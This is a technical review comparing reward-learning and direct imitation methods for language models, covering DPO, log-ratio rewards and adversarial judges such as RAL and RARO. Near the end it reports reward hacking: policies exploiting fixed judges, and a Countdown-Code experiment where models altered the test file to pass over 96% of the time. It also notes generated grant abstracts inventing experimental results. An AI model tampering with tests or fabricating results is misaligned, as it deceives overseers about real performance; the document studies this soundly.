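A policy is optimal for its own implicit reward only under the matching KL weight and reference. With π_half as the reference and β = 1, the best policy for the Dense-Path reward is πSFT, so a perfect optimizer would leave πSFT unchanged. Li, Vu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.00001. At the exact optimum, this would multiply the log-ratio by 100,000 and make the policy collapse onto its highest-reward responses. Stopping early leaves the policy some distance past πSFT, in the same direction as the second half of SFT. This is extrapolation, as with the reward that Sun and van der Schaar derived from fine-tuned and base samples.

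Sharpening, which makes likely responses even more likely, doesn't explain the gain well. Rewarding log πSFT alone amounts to sharpening, and it did no better than SFT on any model except Gemma, where it won 50.6% of comparisons. Dense-Path also kept its advantage over the SFT model when the researchers varied both models' sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely tokens. One could test the extrapolation account without further training by adding a multiple of log πSFT − log π_half to the SFT model's scores at each token. If this gave similar win rates, reinforcement learning would be only one way to move the model in that direction.

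Their paper also includes a guarantee that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in estimated reward minus twice the response length times the largest error on any token. With responses of up to 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token allows the true gain to fall short of the estimated gain by about 20, so the guarantee is weak for long responses.

For robots, lowering the penalty weight β below α also gives the agent a reason to return to familiar states. When β = α, the value of future rewards, net of the penalty, is zero in every state, so the agent gains nothing by returning. When β is smaller, that value is positive wherever the cloned policy differs from the prior. In the earlier example of two openings, halving the weight likewise made the best policy choose the opening with more reward ahead of it 62% of the time instead of 50%.

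Trial and error helps a robot because small errors and disturbances push it into states the expert never visited, and cloning alone doesn't teach it how to get back. By trying actions, it learns how they affect its environment. A language model has less to learn about its environment, since choosing a token simply appends it to the text. It can still drift into a passage unlike any demonstration, but the reward there comes from the same fine-tuned model whose reliability is in doubt.

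## Why learning a reward first can help when the target is the same

In experiments, training through a reward often works better than fitting the policy directly, even when both have the same target. In theory it has no advantage, and it adds a second model that can be wrong and a sampling stage that creates no information. Swamy and colleagues studied this discrepancy using human preference data, where a developer can either train the policy on the labeled pairs with DPO or first learn a reward model from the same pairs. They conclude that a reward is often simpler than the policy it implies, and therefore easier to learn. This is less clearly true of a log-ratio reward learned from demonstrations.

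### When the two routes give the same policy

Any policy can serve as a reward model if it scores a response by its total log-probability, log π(y|x). Swamy and colleagues call this a local reward model, because the score is a sum of one term per token. A global reward model reads the whole response and outputs a single score. Suppose that the two kinds can express exactly the same set of scores, and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which amounts to a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution. Two steps then prove that the routes are equivalent:

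1. Direct training and reward learning minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs over the same set of scores, so they reach the same solution. If direct training gives the policy π̂, the learned reward is r̂(x,y) = log π̂(y|x).
2. The best policy for r̂ with an entropy bonus is proportional to exp(r̂), which is π̂ again.

This holds for any number of pairs, however poorly they cover the possible responses. With an ordinary reference model, the proof also assumes that the policy class contains the policies that minimize the direct losses over all possible policies.

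The equivalence can fail when either the reward model or the policy is more limited than the other. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze these cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but no available policy is optimal for it, learning a reward first finds the best available policy, while DPO may not. If the reward model is too limited and the policy is not, DPO does at least as well. Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model matched this analysis. Reward-based training did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and an online version of DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model.

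### The summarization experiments

Swamy and colleagues kept the two models as similar as they could. They started with Pythia, a family of open language models, and fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 summaries of forum posts. For the direct route, they then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on about 93,000 human preference pairs.

For the reward route, they added one linear layer to the same fine-tuned model and trained it as a global reward model on the same pairs. A policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. They trained on these new pairs with the same DPO loss and settings as the direct route, so only the data differed.

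GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The table gives Swamy and colleagues' win rates in percent, over three training seeds:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on human pairs, two epochs | 52.2 | |
| Reward route, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
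| Reward route, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The reward route beat DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes with the same number of training steps. Starting from the DPO model, it also beat a second epoch of DPO by 7 points. A win rate on 600 posts has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the order of the last two rows for the larger model means little. To check that the policies weren't just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the paper also reports the regularized likelihood objective, which the reward route improved too.

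### Explanations that fall short

Learning a reward first may help because feedback on the policy's own samples is inherently more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model labeling those samples was learned from the same human pairs, so its labels add no new information, by the earlier argument. But that argument doesn't account for limits on computation, and a real learner might still benefit from the samples.

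Swamy and colleagues accept that regularization contributes to the gap, but not that it explains all of it. DPO may fail to keep the policy near the reference model because it never samples from the policy to measure the distance. But in earlier studies, adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it, and a preference method with no reference model did well on several benchmarks. In the summarization experiments, both routes also used the same form of regularization.

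The new pairs might also make optimization easier, even if they are logically redundant. Filling in extra squares of a Sudoku makes it quicker to solve, although the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers added the prompts from the fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the number of machine-labeled pairs, but the win rate barely changed. This is evidence that adding more redundant data does not keep helping, though the first 93,000 pairs may already have provided most of the benefit.

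Reward models might instead make better use of varied data. A few successful routes through a maze can teach a reward model what success looks like, while a policy needs to know which way to turn at every junction. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. Learning a reward first still improved the DPO model.

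When training started from the fine-tuned model, however, the reward route only matched DPO on this narrow dataset. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward model was relabeling samples from the same source that GPT-4o had already labeled. But the result suggests that part of the original gap came from where the pairs were sampled. If the reward route helped only because a reward is simpler to learn, it should have kept its advantage here.

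The last explanation is that global reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. The researchers trained global, local and DPO reward models on the same pairs. The global model predicted held-out human choices best, and the DPO model did worst. The same ranking emerged as N grew when each model chose the best of N new summaries. Global reward models do generalize better, but this does not explain why they are already better on familiar data.

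### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A small example shows how a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Suppose a response has an opening (I or II) and an ending (good or bad). The base model uses both openings equally often, but it produces a good ending 90% of the time after opening I and only 10% of the time after opening II. The reward is 2 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one.

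A reward model only has to recognize good endings. With β = 1, the best policy must also choose opening I 80% of the time, because the base model is more likely to reach a good ending from it. The reward doesn't score openings, so the policy has to learn this from the base model's behavior. In longer responses, the same is true at every token. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy has a harder target than a reward model, since each token's probability depends on both the reward and the base model's likely continuations.

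They also prove that this can increase the amount of data needed. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. Reward learning can take advantage of this sparsity, but the policy's target generally involves all d features. With n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error shrinks like k·log d/n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n once n is large. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k·log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for DPO, ignoring constants. Achieving the smaller error requires searching for the best set of k features, which is slow. The error bound they prove for a faster estimator shrinks only like √(k·log d/n), which is worse than d/n when n is large. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, ordinary reward learning outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

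The equivalence theorem concerns the exact optimum on a given dataset, so it doesn't rule out such an advantage. Swamy and colleagues assume that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to find simple functions, even when complicated ones are available. Under this assumption, reward learning finds a simple reward, and policy optimization returns the policy that is optimal for it. The two stages together search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies.

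Their theorem makes this precise for a set R_sim of simple rewards and the set Π(R_sim) of policies that are optimal for them. If the policy class can represent all of these policies exactly, then learning the best reward in R_sim and optimizing it gives the same policy as maximizing likelihood directly over Π(R_sim). Learning the reward first therefore restricts the policy to Π(R_sim), and nobody knows a convenient way to impose the same restriction on DPO. The theorem does not prove that networks learn simple rewards, or that people's preferences among summaries follow a simple reward.

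For summaries, the best evidence that the reward is simple comes from varying the size of the reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. A larger reward model also didn't help the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, but a larger policy improved the results.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) disputes this account. A language model used as an implicit reward model can check responses without being able to generate good ones, so it need not be a poor judge just because generation is hard. Razin and colleagues find that implicit reward models rely more on superficial token-level cues and often generalize worse as a result, even on familiar data. This would also explain why global reward models predicted human choices better.

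### Where the advantage disappears

If the generation-verification gap causes the advantage, removing the gap should remove the advantage. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

First, they shortened the summaries to two words, so that generating them would take almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round through a reward model raised this to only 23.2%. In the earlier experiment, the same extra round had added almost 10 points.

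Second, they made the reward more complicated by using ROUGE-L to rank summaries. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference that the model isn't given. A perfect reward model would have to encode the reference for every post, which a model could then output as its summary. DPO scored 0.354, the extra round through a reward model 0.352, and a second epoch of DPO 0.358.

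Both results fit the prediction, but each could have another explanation. The policy sampled at a low temperature, so its 25 two-word summaries may have been nearly identical, leaving little for the reward model to choose between. A reward that depends on unseen text is hard to predict from the post and the summary, so the reward model may have been poor, and a poor reward model wouldn't help whether or not the prediction is right.

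With enough preference pairs, direct training should learn the policy fully, and the reward route's advantage should vanish. The researchers tested this by training on different fractions of the dataset, but the reward route stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of DPO throughout. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy. That is plausible, but the experiment did not show the predicted convergence.

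### Whether a log-ratio reward is simple

Swamy and colleagues say that similar arguments could apply to supervised fine-tuning. But people's preferences might depend on a few qualities of a summary, whereas the log-ratio must account for every difference between the demonstrator and the base model. The openings and endings show how much this matters. The table compares two demonstrators:

| Response | Base model | Demonstrator 1 | Log-ratio 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Log-ratio 2 |
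|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, good | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| I, bad | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.43 | 0.025 | −0.69 |
| II, good | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.475 | 2.25 |
| II, bad | 0.45 | 0.11 | −1.43 | 0.025 | −2.89 |

Demonstrator 1 is the best policy from the earlier example, the base model reweighted toward good endings. Its log-ratio depends only on the ending, so a simple classifier can learn it. A policy is harder to learn because it needs separate adjustments for the opening and the ending. For a good ending, the two adjustments add up to 0.57 after either opening, but they are 0.48 and 0.09 after opening I, and −0.94 and 1.51 after opening II.

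Demonstrator 2 uses both openings equally and ends well 95% of the time after either one. This behavior is easy to describe and imitate, but its log-ratio is complicated. A good ending gets a reward of 2.25 after opening II but only 0.05 after opening I, because the base model rarely ends well after opening II. The reward has to encode this weakness of the base model, which is unrelated to the demonstrator's behavior.

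The log-ratio is generally simple when the demonstrator resembles the base model reweighted by a few qualities. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model comes close to this, but a human expert may not.

Developers can make the reward simple on purpose by giving the classifier only selected features, as discriminator-guided reinforcement learning did successfully for images. A weaker argument for simplicity is that the expert and the base model share most of their grammar and general knowledge, which cancels in the ratio. Supervised fine-tuning has the same advantage, because it starts from the base model and so also has only the differences to learn.

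The published gains on text are weaker evidence than they seem. Swamy and colleagues cite SPIN among the results that favor interactive training on demonstrations, but SPIN uses the policy as its own reward model, so a simpler reward model can't explain its gains. They also cite Sun and van der Schaar, whose best reward did not use the demonstrations as positive examples.

*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own samples to match the features of reference responses. It reports the same accuracy as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, without using a checker or a reward. This supports training a model on its own samples and comparing whole responses by their features, but it doesn't test whether learning a log-ratio separately is easier than learning a policy.

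A developer could test this by training small and large classifiers on the same demonstrations and base samples, then comparing the policies trained with each. If the small classifier's policy does as well, the useful part of the log-ratio is probably simple.

### Answering correctly without matching a distribution

A person who asks a mathematics question usually wants one correct solution and doesn't care how often the expert would have written it that way. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this goal. In its basic setting, each question has one or more correct answers, and the demonstrator always gives a correct one but may choose among them in any way. The learner is given a finite set R of candidate rules for which answers are correct, and R contains the true rule. The learner succeeds if its answers to new questions are correct,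 whether or not their frequencies match the demonstrator's.

Matching how often the demonstrator gives each answer can be much harder than answering correctly. Suppose there are infinitely many questions and every answer to every question is correct. Answering correctly then takes no training. But the demonstrator may favor different answers on each question, and no number of demonstrations reveals those preferences on questions that weren't demonstrated.

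Supervised fine-tuning is a form of maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood works well when the demonstrator is always correct and belongs to a known finite set Π of policies, with error at most proportional to log|Π|/m after m demonstrations. But if only the set of rules is small, the demonstrator could be any of infinitely many policies, and maximum likelihood can fail in two ways.

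In the first example, one rule accepts only the answer 0 and the other accepts both 0 and 1. The first rule is true, so every demonstration is 0. Maximum likelihood over all policies that always satisfy one of the two rules determines the answers to questions in the training data. It adds no constraint on the answers to new questions, so a policy that answers 1 to all of them also maximizes the likelihood. This is a worst case, and a neural network that had seen only 0s would almost certainly keep answering 0.

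The second example allows only two policies, each of which chooses evenly among the answers its rule accepts. Suppose there is one question with 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them, the false rule accepts 10, and they share a single answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The false rule's policy gives that answer probability 1/10, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule's policy, which is correct only 10% of the time. An unrestricted model would do better by copying the demonstrated answer.

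Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight for every candidate rule:

1. Start each rule with weight 1.
2. For each question, give the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer and discard every rule that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The last step is surprising because the learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. It works because the total weight can't increase. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so the rules that step 4 doubles weigh no more in total than the rules that step 3 discards for accepting only the learner's answer. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M. It can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, which is 19 for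 a million rules. Without step 4, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to |R|.

When the demonstrator is always correct, a version for ordinary training data has an error proportional to log|R|/m, regardless of how many correct answers each question has. Another version handles graded rewards and imperfect demonstrators, but it learns more slowly when the demonstrator makes many errors.

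This is a good argument for learning rewards from demonstrations, but it doesn't favor the log-ratio reward with an equally weighted penalty. The best policy for that objective is the demonstration distribution, so reaching it means learning that distribution, which is the harder problem. The weighted learner avoids that problem by choosing answers that do well under many plausible rules, without identifying the true rule or the demonstrator's habits. But it needs a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a neural reward model. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to build a practical version for language models and which set of rewards it should use.

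## Learning from demonstrated answers when the reasoning is hidden

Many demonstrations contain only an answer, such as a poem published without its drafts or corrected code uploaded without the thinking behind it. But language models often write out reasoning, z, before the answer, y. In this setting, training through a reward has produced its largest gains over supervised fine-tuning, in one case from 0.5% to 94.9% accuracy. Both methods aim to reproduce the demonstrator's answers. Much of the gain comes from the reasoning, which fine-tuning on answers alone removes.

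### What the answers determine

A model that reasons first defines a joint distribution π(z,y|x). The probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could precede it:

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z,y|x)

The demonstration distribution pD(y|x) covers only the answer, so two models can match it exactly while reasoning in completely different ways.

The log-ratio reward needs little change. The developer samples full responses from the base model, discards the reasoning, and trains the classifier to separate the remaining answers from the demonstrated ones. The ideal score is log pD(y|x) − log π0(y|x), whatever reasoning led to y. The KL penalty does depend on the reasoning, because it covers everything the model writes. By the chain rule for KL, it splits into two parts, as it did for classifiers restricted to chosen features, with the answer now as the only feature:

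KL( π(z,y|x) ‖ π0(z,y|x) ) = KL( π(y|x) ‖ π0(y|x) ) + E_π[ KL( π(z|x,y) ‖ π0(z|x,y) ) ]

At β = 1, the reward combines with the first part as before, which leaves

J(π) = −KL( π(y|x) ‖ pD(y|x) ) − E_π[ KL( π(z|x,y) ‖ π0(z|x,y) ) ]

Only one policy brings both terms to zero:

π∗(z,y|x) = pD(y|x) · π0(z|x,y)

This policy gives each answer as often as the demonstrator does and reaches it by the reasoning the base model uses when it gives that answer.

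The overall mix of reasoning still changes, because reasoning that tends to end in the demonstrator's answers becomes more common. Suppose the base model works through a problem 20% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. The rest of the time it guesses, and is right in 5% of those cases. The demonstrator is right 98% of the time.

| Response | Base model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Works it through, right | 0.18 | 0.802 |
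| Works it through, wrong | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Guesses, right | 0.04 | 0.178 |
| Guesses, wrong | 0.76 | 0.019 |

The share of problems that the model works through rises from 20% to 80%. Among right answers, the share is 82% under both policies.

The best policy guesses right 90% of the time, which a small model may be unable to do. If training can change how often the model works problems through, but not how accurate it is afterward, the best policy works through 95% of problems and gets 86% right. A reward on answers alone can therefore teach a model to reason more, if some of its reasoning already helps.

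### Fine-tuning on bare answers

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data usually places the demonstrated answer directly after the prompt, which trains the model to guess. This does no harm if the model can produce the answer in one step, and the ideal result is still pD. If the model needs intermediate steps, the proof no longer applies, because it assumes the policy can match pD.

A version of fine-tuning that kept the reasoning would maximize π(y|x) itself. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, explain that this is impractical because the sum runs over too many possible chains of reasoning. The gradient shows what sampling would have to achieve:

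∇ log π(y|x) = E_π(z|x,y)[ ∇ log π(z,y|x) ]

The average covers only reasoning that ends in exactly the demonstrated answer. In the example above, about 22% of the base model's samples end in the right answer, so sampling would work. For a poem, almost no sample would end in the expert's exact text. A reward model avoids this problem by giving some reward to a different poem that resembles the expert's. Methods with implicit rewards also have to compute the sum over hidden reasoning, because they need log π(y|x), whereas a classifier needs only samples.

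### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

The October 2026 paper *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* tests this setting most fully. In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), each round of training has five steps:

1. The generator writes several responses to each prompt, each with reasoning and an answer.
2. A separate language model, the judge, receives the prompt and one answer, without the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one.
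3. The judge's probability of A becomes the reward. A response in the wrong format earns zero.
4. GRPO updates the generator, with a KL penalty to the initial model at a weight between 0.005 and 0.05.
5. The judge trains on reference answers and the generator's new answers. It usually skips this step when its recent accuracy is above a threshold.

The researchers first chose three tasks with automatic checkers, which RAL used only for evaluation. One was to multiply two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, the model combines three or four numbers into a Python expression that equals a target. The third task was to derive a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. All scores are percentages:

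| Task and generator size | Supervised fine-tuning | RL with the checker | RAL, judge of equal size | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) |
| SMILES to formula, 8B | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) |

The Countdown-Code scores are average rewards, where a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2. If every answer was well-formed, scores of 44.9 and 87.8 mean that about 31% and 85% of answers were correct.

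The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning, as they had in training. An accuracy of 0.5% on 800 multiplication problems is four correct answers. The comparison is mostly between a model that can write out its working and one that has to give the product immediately.

Fine-tuning beat RAL by 13 points on the SMILES task, and the researchers suggest that explicit reasoning matters less for this task. Fine-tuning also beat reinforcement learning with the real checker by 27 points, so errors in the judge can't be the main reason that RAL lost. RAL may have beaten the checker because a judge can score one wrong answer above another, while a checker that gives every attempt at a problem the same score provides no learning signal. On the other two tasks, RAL's lead over the checker is within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer.

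Judge size mattered a great deal. On Countdown-Code, small judges led to a plateau or a decline, while a 14-billion-parameter judge nearly matched the checker. A 32-billion-parameter judge, 19 times the size of the generator, surpassed the checker after 4,000 steps. Larger judges' scores also corresponded more closely to how far a wrong answer was from the target. Checking an answer is easier than finding one on these tasks, but the judge has to check it in a single token without reasoning, which may be why it needs to be large.

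The title's "reference samples alone" is a slight overstatement. The judge's prompt for Countdown-Code lists the rules for a valid solution, and the prompt for multiplication describes the references as exact products. A pretrained judge can use these descriptions, so some of the information in the reward came from the researchers.

### Imitating grant abstracts

The most ambitious experiment had no checker. A 32-billion-parameter generator wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles. The judge had 235 billion parameters and was trained on about 20,000 real abstracts. Evaluators then tried to tell which of two abstracts for the same title was generated, and a perfect imitation would fool them 50% of the time.

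| Writer | Fooled language models | Fooled biomedical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| RAL | 35% | 55% |

RAL's improvement against the language models, averaged over five of them, is large. The human result is less certain, because the untrained generator already fooled experts 44% of the time and the margin of error on RAL's 55% is 9 points. Fine-tuning has the same ideal target as RAL, but the model fine-tuned on the same abstracts again wrote without reasoning, and the language models still detected its output easily.

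An abstract can fool an expert without describing any real science. The generator was given only the title, so it had to make up the preliminary results. One abstract reports that a new treatment for kidney injury outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. Real abstracts contain claims like this, so a model that imitates them well will too, whether or not anyone has done the experiment.

### Differences from a fixed log-ratio reward

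RAL departs from the ideal setup in three ways. Its reward is the judge's probability D instead of the logit, its negatives come from the current policy, and its KL weight is far below 1.

The small KL weight would be a serious problem if the judge were trained only once. In the toy case, suppose an ideal judge is trained against the base model and the generator then maximizes D with a KL weight of 0.02. The best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.00, 0.25 and 0.75. If the judge instead retrains until it is ideal for the current policy, training settles at about 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29, close to the demonstrator's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. As the policy approaches the demonstrator, D approaches one half for every response, so the generator gains less by favoring any one of them. The penalty then only pulls the policy slightly back toward the base model.

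Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work out what a continually retrained classifier rewards on average. With the logit, the average reward is −KL(π‖pD), as in the adversarial approach described earlier. With D, it is

E_π[D] = ½ − ¼·Σ (pD − π)² / (pD + π)

The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero only when π = pD. They prefer D to the logit because D always lies between 0 and 1, while the unbounded logit can make training noisy.

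In practice, each policy update treats the judge as fixed. This still gives the exact gradient of the average reward when the reward is the logit, but not when it is D, because the exact gradient would then weight each response by D² instead of D. Both weightings favor the same responses, and neither favors any response once π = pD.

RAL therefore shows that imitation through reinforcement learning can work well on text, but it doesn't test the ideal reduction. The reduction assumes an exact, fixed log-ratio reward, weighted equally with the KL penalty, and assumes that both methods being compared can represent the demonstrator. RAL's reward changes throughout training, and the fine-tuned models it beats had to answer without reasoning.

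### Four related methods

Other researchers have trained language models on similar rewards, with different amounts of supervision. RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, also uses demonstrated answers without reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which requires the expert's reasoning as well. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to imitate a proprietary model's ordinary chat responses. Damani and colleagues combine demonstrations with an automatic checker.

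| Method | Positives | Negatives | Reward | KL weight | Result against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Expert answers | Current and past policy answers | 1 if the critic prefers the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie | 0.001 | Countdown: 54.4% against 40.7% |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Expert reasoning, and policy reasoning that reaches the expert's answer | Policy reasoning that reaches another answer, and corrupted expert reasoning | Clipped logit, averaged over tokens | Not stated | Grade-school mathematics: 85.8% against 70.1% |
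| Chi and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat responses | Current student responses | Bradley–Terry score | 0.001 | Chat score: 52.1 against 50.6 |
| Damani and colleagues | Human bug fixes or stories | Policy responses that pass the checker | D if the response passes, otherwise 0 | 0, or 0.001 for stories | Bug fixing: accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with little gain from fine-tuning |

RARO provides the clearest evidence that the gains depend on reasoning. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model scored 40.7% regardless of its token budget. RARO scored 33.1% with a budget of 256 tokens, roughly matched the fine-tuned model at 512, and reached 61.3% at 4,096.

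Cai and colleagues also tested a method without a reward model, which rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more likely, using log π(y|x,z) or a related score. The average of log π(y|x,z) over the model's reasoning is never higher than log π(y|x), so raising it is an approximate way to maximize log π(y|x), which fine-tuning on bare answers does not do. On DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% before training, 42.3% after fine-tuning, 49.3% with the likelihood reward and 57.5% with RARO. The likelihood reward therefore achieved about half of RARO's lead over fine-tuning without learning a separate reward. On Countdown, however, it scored only 2.2%, perhaps because the initial model's probabilities for the expert's answers were uninformative.

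The critic in RARO is the same language model as the policy, with a different prompt. It reasons about the expert's answer and the policy's, then chooses one or declares a tie. On the mathematics tasks, a tie earns the critic 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 it would average by guessing between the answers. A critic that maximizes its reward will declare a tie whenever its confidence in either answer is below 55%. If it does so for every response to a prompt, the policy receives 0.6 for each and has nothing to learn from. This makes training more stable near the end but removes the incentive to correct small remaining differences.

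### Superficial cues

When Damani and colleagues gave their classifier complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. Results improved when another model first summarized each story's plot, style and tone. RAL's judge for Countdown-Code likewise receives only the expression and whether the model altered the test file, which leaves little style to detect.

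Fanconi and colleagues counter this problem by using text from the policy as both positive and negative examples for the classifier, counting the policy's reasoning as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, removing this rule cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56% to 31%. But an automatic checker for these problems also compares the final answer with a known correct one, so this method uses more than the log-ratio between expert and policy. Its advantage over fine-tuning in seven of nine settings depends on choosing the best of three reward designs for each setting.

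The distillation results suggest that retraining the classifier doesn't remove every obvious difference. Supervised fine-tuning matched the length of GPT-5-Chat's responses more closely than training against the classifier did. On the main test set, GPT-5-Chat's responses averaged 329 tokens, compared with 319 for the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student and 439 for the student trained against the classifier.

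### Instability

A judge becomes easy to exploit when it is no longer updated. Chi and colleagues trained a classifier as the judge on a frozen student's responses and then kept the classifier fixed. After about 300 steps of policy training, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the classifier, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

RAL reports a stranger failure with a fixed judge. The model had to write research abstracts without being told the field, and the reference abstracts were all biomedical. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told this and compared each generated abstract with a real one. By the end of training, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With RAL's continually trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and remained varied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect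 of retraining, because Haiku had never trained on the reference abstracts.

A judge that keeps training, but only on recent responses, can stop recognizing the policy's old tricks, and the policy then uses them again. When Cai and colleagues removed past answers from the critic's training data, its reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated nearly everything a tie. RAL's grant experiment and the method of Damani and colleagues also keep old responses for this reason. Even so, performance on the grant abstracts rose and fell repeatedly, and RARO's scores on poetry oscillated.

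More detailed rewards can worsen results. Fanconi and colleagues obtained 85.8% on grade-school mathematics with one 7-billion-parameter model when the reward was a single score per response, and 38.4% when it was a score for every token. They attribute the instability of per-token rewards to classifier errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier.

It is also unclear how strong the judge should be. Chi and colleagues found no benefit from a classifier larger than the student, whereas RAL needed larger judges to match the checkers on multiplication and Countdown-Code. One possible reason is that RAL skips updates to limit how far the judge can get ahead of the student. Another is that judging whether an expression is correct takes more capacity than judging the style of a chat response.

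### Whether the policy can exceed the demonstrator

An ideal imitator performs exactly as well as the demonstrator, but a policy that has not reached the optimum may avoid some of the demonstrator's rarer mistakes. A checker or a large pretrained judge can also add knowledge from outside the demonstrations.

Most of the experiments can't detect such an improvement. The multiplication references are exact products, and the RAL and RARO versions of Countdown include only correct reference solutions. RAL can match or beat reinforcement learning with a checker on these tasks, but it can't beat a demonstrator who is always right. On open-ended writing, RARO's poems won 25% of comparisons with the expert's, compared with 5.9% for fine-tuning, so the expert was still well ahead.

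Chi and colleagues' student scored slightly higher than its teacher, 52.1 against 51.7, with GPT-4o as the grader. But the student's responses were a third longer than the teacher's. If the grader favors longer responses, the student could have gained the extra 0.4 points by imitating the teacher less accurately.

The checker clearly helped in the experiments by Damani and colleagues. Without it, their classifier kept bug fixes small, like human fixes, but didn't improve accuracy. RAL succeeded with a judge alone, which doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because Damani and colleagues used a classifier the same size as the policy and one pass through their data took fewer than 200 training steps, compared with thousands for RAL.

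Their version of Countdown-Code comes closest to testing whether a policy can avoid a demonstrator's faults. In 10% of the demonstrations, they deliberately included cheating that altered the test file to pass without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning with the exploitable checker alone led to cheating more than 96% of the time. With the classifier added, the rate was about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. An exact imitator would have cheated about 10% of the time, so the policy cheated less than the demonstrator because it imitated imperfectly. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because an ideal classifier would reward cheating whenever the policy cheated less often than the demonstrator. Repeating the experiment with several rates of cheating and much longer training would show whether the policy eventually picks up the fault.
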